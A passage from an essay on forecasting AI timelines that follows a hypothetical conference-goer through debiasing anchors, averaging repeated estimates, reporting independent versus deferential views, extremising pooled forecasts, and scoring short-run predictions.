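After three days of hearing "2030", she may treat that date as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. *50 Years of Anchoring*, which pools 2,603 measurements from anchoring research, reports a large average effect of 0.82 standard deviations. One remedy is to "consider the opposite", here by writing down two reasons why 2030 might be too early.

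*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) tested this remedy on 1,221 public employees in the United Kingdom. One task was to set a maximum number of days for answering emails from citizens. People who had first seen a low number chose 3.7 days on average, and people who had seen a high one chose 23.7. Others first had to give two reasons why the number was too low or too high, and their averages were 5.2 and 19.0 days, a gap about 31% smaller. In a second task, rating an employee's performance, the gap was 47% smaller.

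Listing two reasons why a number might be wrong seems to be enough. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on hindsight bias in which listing two reasons helped but listing ten did not. People who struggle to think of more reasons may decide that the number was right after all. Other experiments have found that considering the opposite corrects people's judgments more than telling them to be fair and unbiased does.

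The guests may know something, so the conference-goer should not try to remove the influence of their date entirely. Her old forecast is an anchor too, so she should also write down two reasons why 2034 might be too late.

Considering the opposite also lets people get a second opinion from themselves. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* describes a method by Herzog and Hertwig in which people assume their first estimate is wrong, think of reasons why, work out what those reasons imply, and make a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy about half as much as averaging with another person's estimate would have.

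A second estimate may help more if people wait before making it. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people answered eight factual questions twice. Averaging the two answers reduced squared error, compared with the first answer alone, by 8% when people gave the second answer immediately and by 18% when they gave it three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that averaging helped in both cases.

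A Dutch casino chain provided a much larger test by inviting visitors to guess the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million of these guesses. Averaging a person's first two guesses reduced squared error by 16–18% if the person made them together and by about 30% if they were more than five weeks apart. Visitors chose when to guess, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, an experiment on matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, a delay did not significantly increase the benefit of averaging.

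Van Dolder and van den Assem also estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be barely better than averaging one guess each from two people. The conference-goer should therefore forecast again after a month without looking at her earlier answer, but she would probably learn more by calling someone who wasn't at the conference. Averaging works best for random errors, so if she thinks the mood of the conference pushed her first forecast in one direction, she should give more weight to the later one.

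### Reporting two forecasts

When a conference-goer gives a friend an AI timeline of 2031, the friend cannot tell whether she worked out the date herself or took it from someone else. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked one out themselves, and worried that hearing the same few views repeated could make a community overconfident.

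Clarke urged people to say whom they defer to and how, and to ask others the same. In one of his sample answers, someone spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but did not know whether they accepted all of its assumptions. In another, someone simply defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines the most. In a third, someone has no view and does not know whom to defer to.

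A fuller version is to give both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, which also takes into account what other people believe. The EA Forum's entry on *independent impression* notes that Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The conference-goer might say that her own reasoning gives 2032, but that she moves to 2031 because two forecasters she trusts give earlier dates. Her friend can then combine her 2032 with other people's independent impressions without counting those two forecasters again. She should use 2031 for her own decisions because it uses more information.

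Clarke explained in the comments that an independent impression can include other people's arguments if she finds them convincing, and excludes only the fact that those people hold their views. A reader warned that people who think they are updating on technical reasons may be deferring to the person who gave them, and that independent and deferential beliefs tend to mix over time. The practice takes almost no effort, but it works only if people answer honestly. Another reader had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to and had mostly received no answer.

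### Combining other people's forecasts

The average of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's, but it can be underconfident. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) explain why with an example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket holds two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it, and gets heads. Anyone who sees the flip should think there is a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If two people each say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should be 2/3. But if they saw different flips of the same coin, it should be 4/5, which is higher than either person's own forecast.

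Moving an average closer to 0 or 1 for this reason is called extremising. How far to move it depends on how much information the forecasters share. In one version of Satopää and colleagues' model, each person holds the same fraction of all the relevant information, and every pair shares the same proportion of it. Suppose ten people each hold 5% of the information and each give a 60% chance.

| Proportion of information that each pair shares | Best combined forecast |
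|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 80% | 62% |
| All of it | 60% |

The proportion of shared information plays the same role here as correlation did in the formula for effective sample size. A forecaster who consults ten people who have read the same essays should therefore move little beyond their average forecast. Satopää and colleagues report that a superforecaster team's average forecast often needs very little or no extremising, because its members are well informed and already share what they know.

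The direction in which to extremise a forecast also depends on the prior probability. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) defines extremising as moving away from the probability implied by prior information alone, rather than away from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. If a milestone has a 10% chance by 2030 based on background knowledge, and a panel's average is 30%, extremising should raise the forecast. A rule that pushed every average towards the nearer of 0 and 1 would lower it.

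There are good reasons not to extremise the average of conference attendees' forecasts. Satopää and colleagues assume each forecaster is well calibrated and set bias aside as a separate problem. If the people invited lean towards early dates, extremising would make that error larger. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that whoever makes the adjustment must choose how far to go, which gives them room to reach the answer they wanted.

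### Keeping score

A forecast for 2034 gives no feedback for years, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. The conference-goer can partly make up for this by writing down probabilities for twenty or so questions that will resolve within a year, such as whether an AI will reach a certain score on a named test. For each question, she should also record the forecast she would get by extending the current trend, since that method did as well as the median forecaster in the persuasion tournament. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four months, the default forecast for a year from now is eight times the current length, and she should have a reason for any forecast that differs from it.

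She will not learn much from twenty questions at first. Even if she is perfectly calibrated when she gives each of twenty unrelated events a 70% chance, there is about an 8% chance that fewer than 11 or more than 17 will happen. Questions about AI are also related to one another, so one surprising model can make all her forecasts look good or bad. Wright and Rowe (2011), in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that evaluating methods for medium- and long-term forecasts requires criteria besides the outcome. One such criterion could be whether a stranger could trace each change in her forecast to something specific.

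She can also test her forecast with a bet. If she believes there is a 43% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, she should be willing to pay up to $43 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. If she wouldn't pay $35, her stated forecast is probably higher than what she believes. However, someone who expects AI to transform the economy may not care much about winning $100 afterwards.

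Betting money on a timeline may not make a forecaster less biased. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, debiasing techniques reduced anchoring but incentives had little or no effect. A bet may help more by making two people agree on exactly what would count as reaching the milestone.

### When discounting becomes an excuse

Routinely discounting what AI insiders said between 2022 and 2026 would have made forecasts worse, as the AI questions in the persuasion tournament showed. People can also use "they are biased" as an excuse not to look at the evidence. If the conference-goer applies it to everything the guests said, no result could change her mind, because she would always hear about it from people who work on AI. She kept the engineer's result at its full ratio of 1.5 in her ledger because selection, though a good reason to give little weight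 to a show of hands, is a poor reason to ignore data she has seen for herself.

A forecaster can protect herself by choosing a specific discount for each piece of evidence and giving a testable reason for it. For example, she can use a conference's guest list to check whether believers are eight times as likely to attend, but not whether "everyone there is in a bubble". She can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the people she suspects of bias. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, a shift that is hard to explain by who attended one conference, although they warn that all these methods have significant limitations.

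The same checks apply to sceptical circles. Suppose she spends a term in a university department that regards early dates as hype, and her probability for 2030 falls from 30% to 15%, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. In her ledger, she assigns 0.85 to a failed attempt to reproduce a famous AI result and 0.8 to a careful argument about why AI struggles with long projects. Five colleagues also dismissed early dates, but they all cited the critique that argument came from, so their opinions add nothing. The product is 0.68, so her probability should have fallen only to about 23%.

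People can also overreact to the other side by moving further from its view. A comment under Clarke's post calls this "anti-deference" and gives the example of Gary Marcus. If nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, his pessimism about current methods might lead people there to expect AGI even sooner. A sceptical department could react the same way to an enthusiastic statement from an AI company. Unless the filter is very strong, a biased person's opinion should be given little weight rather than treated as evidence for the opposite view.

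The conference-goer can also test whether discounting what insiders say improves her forecasts. For each short-run question, she could record two forecasts, one that takes insiders at their word and one that applies her discount. If the undiscounted forecasts are more accurate, she has reason to discount less, at least while AI progress stays fast.
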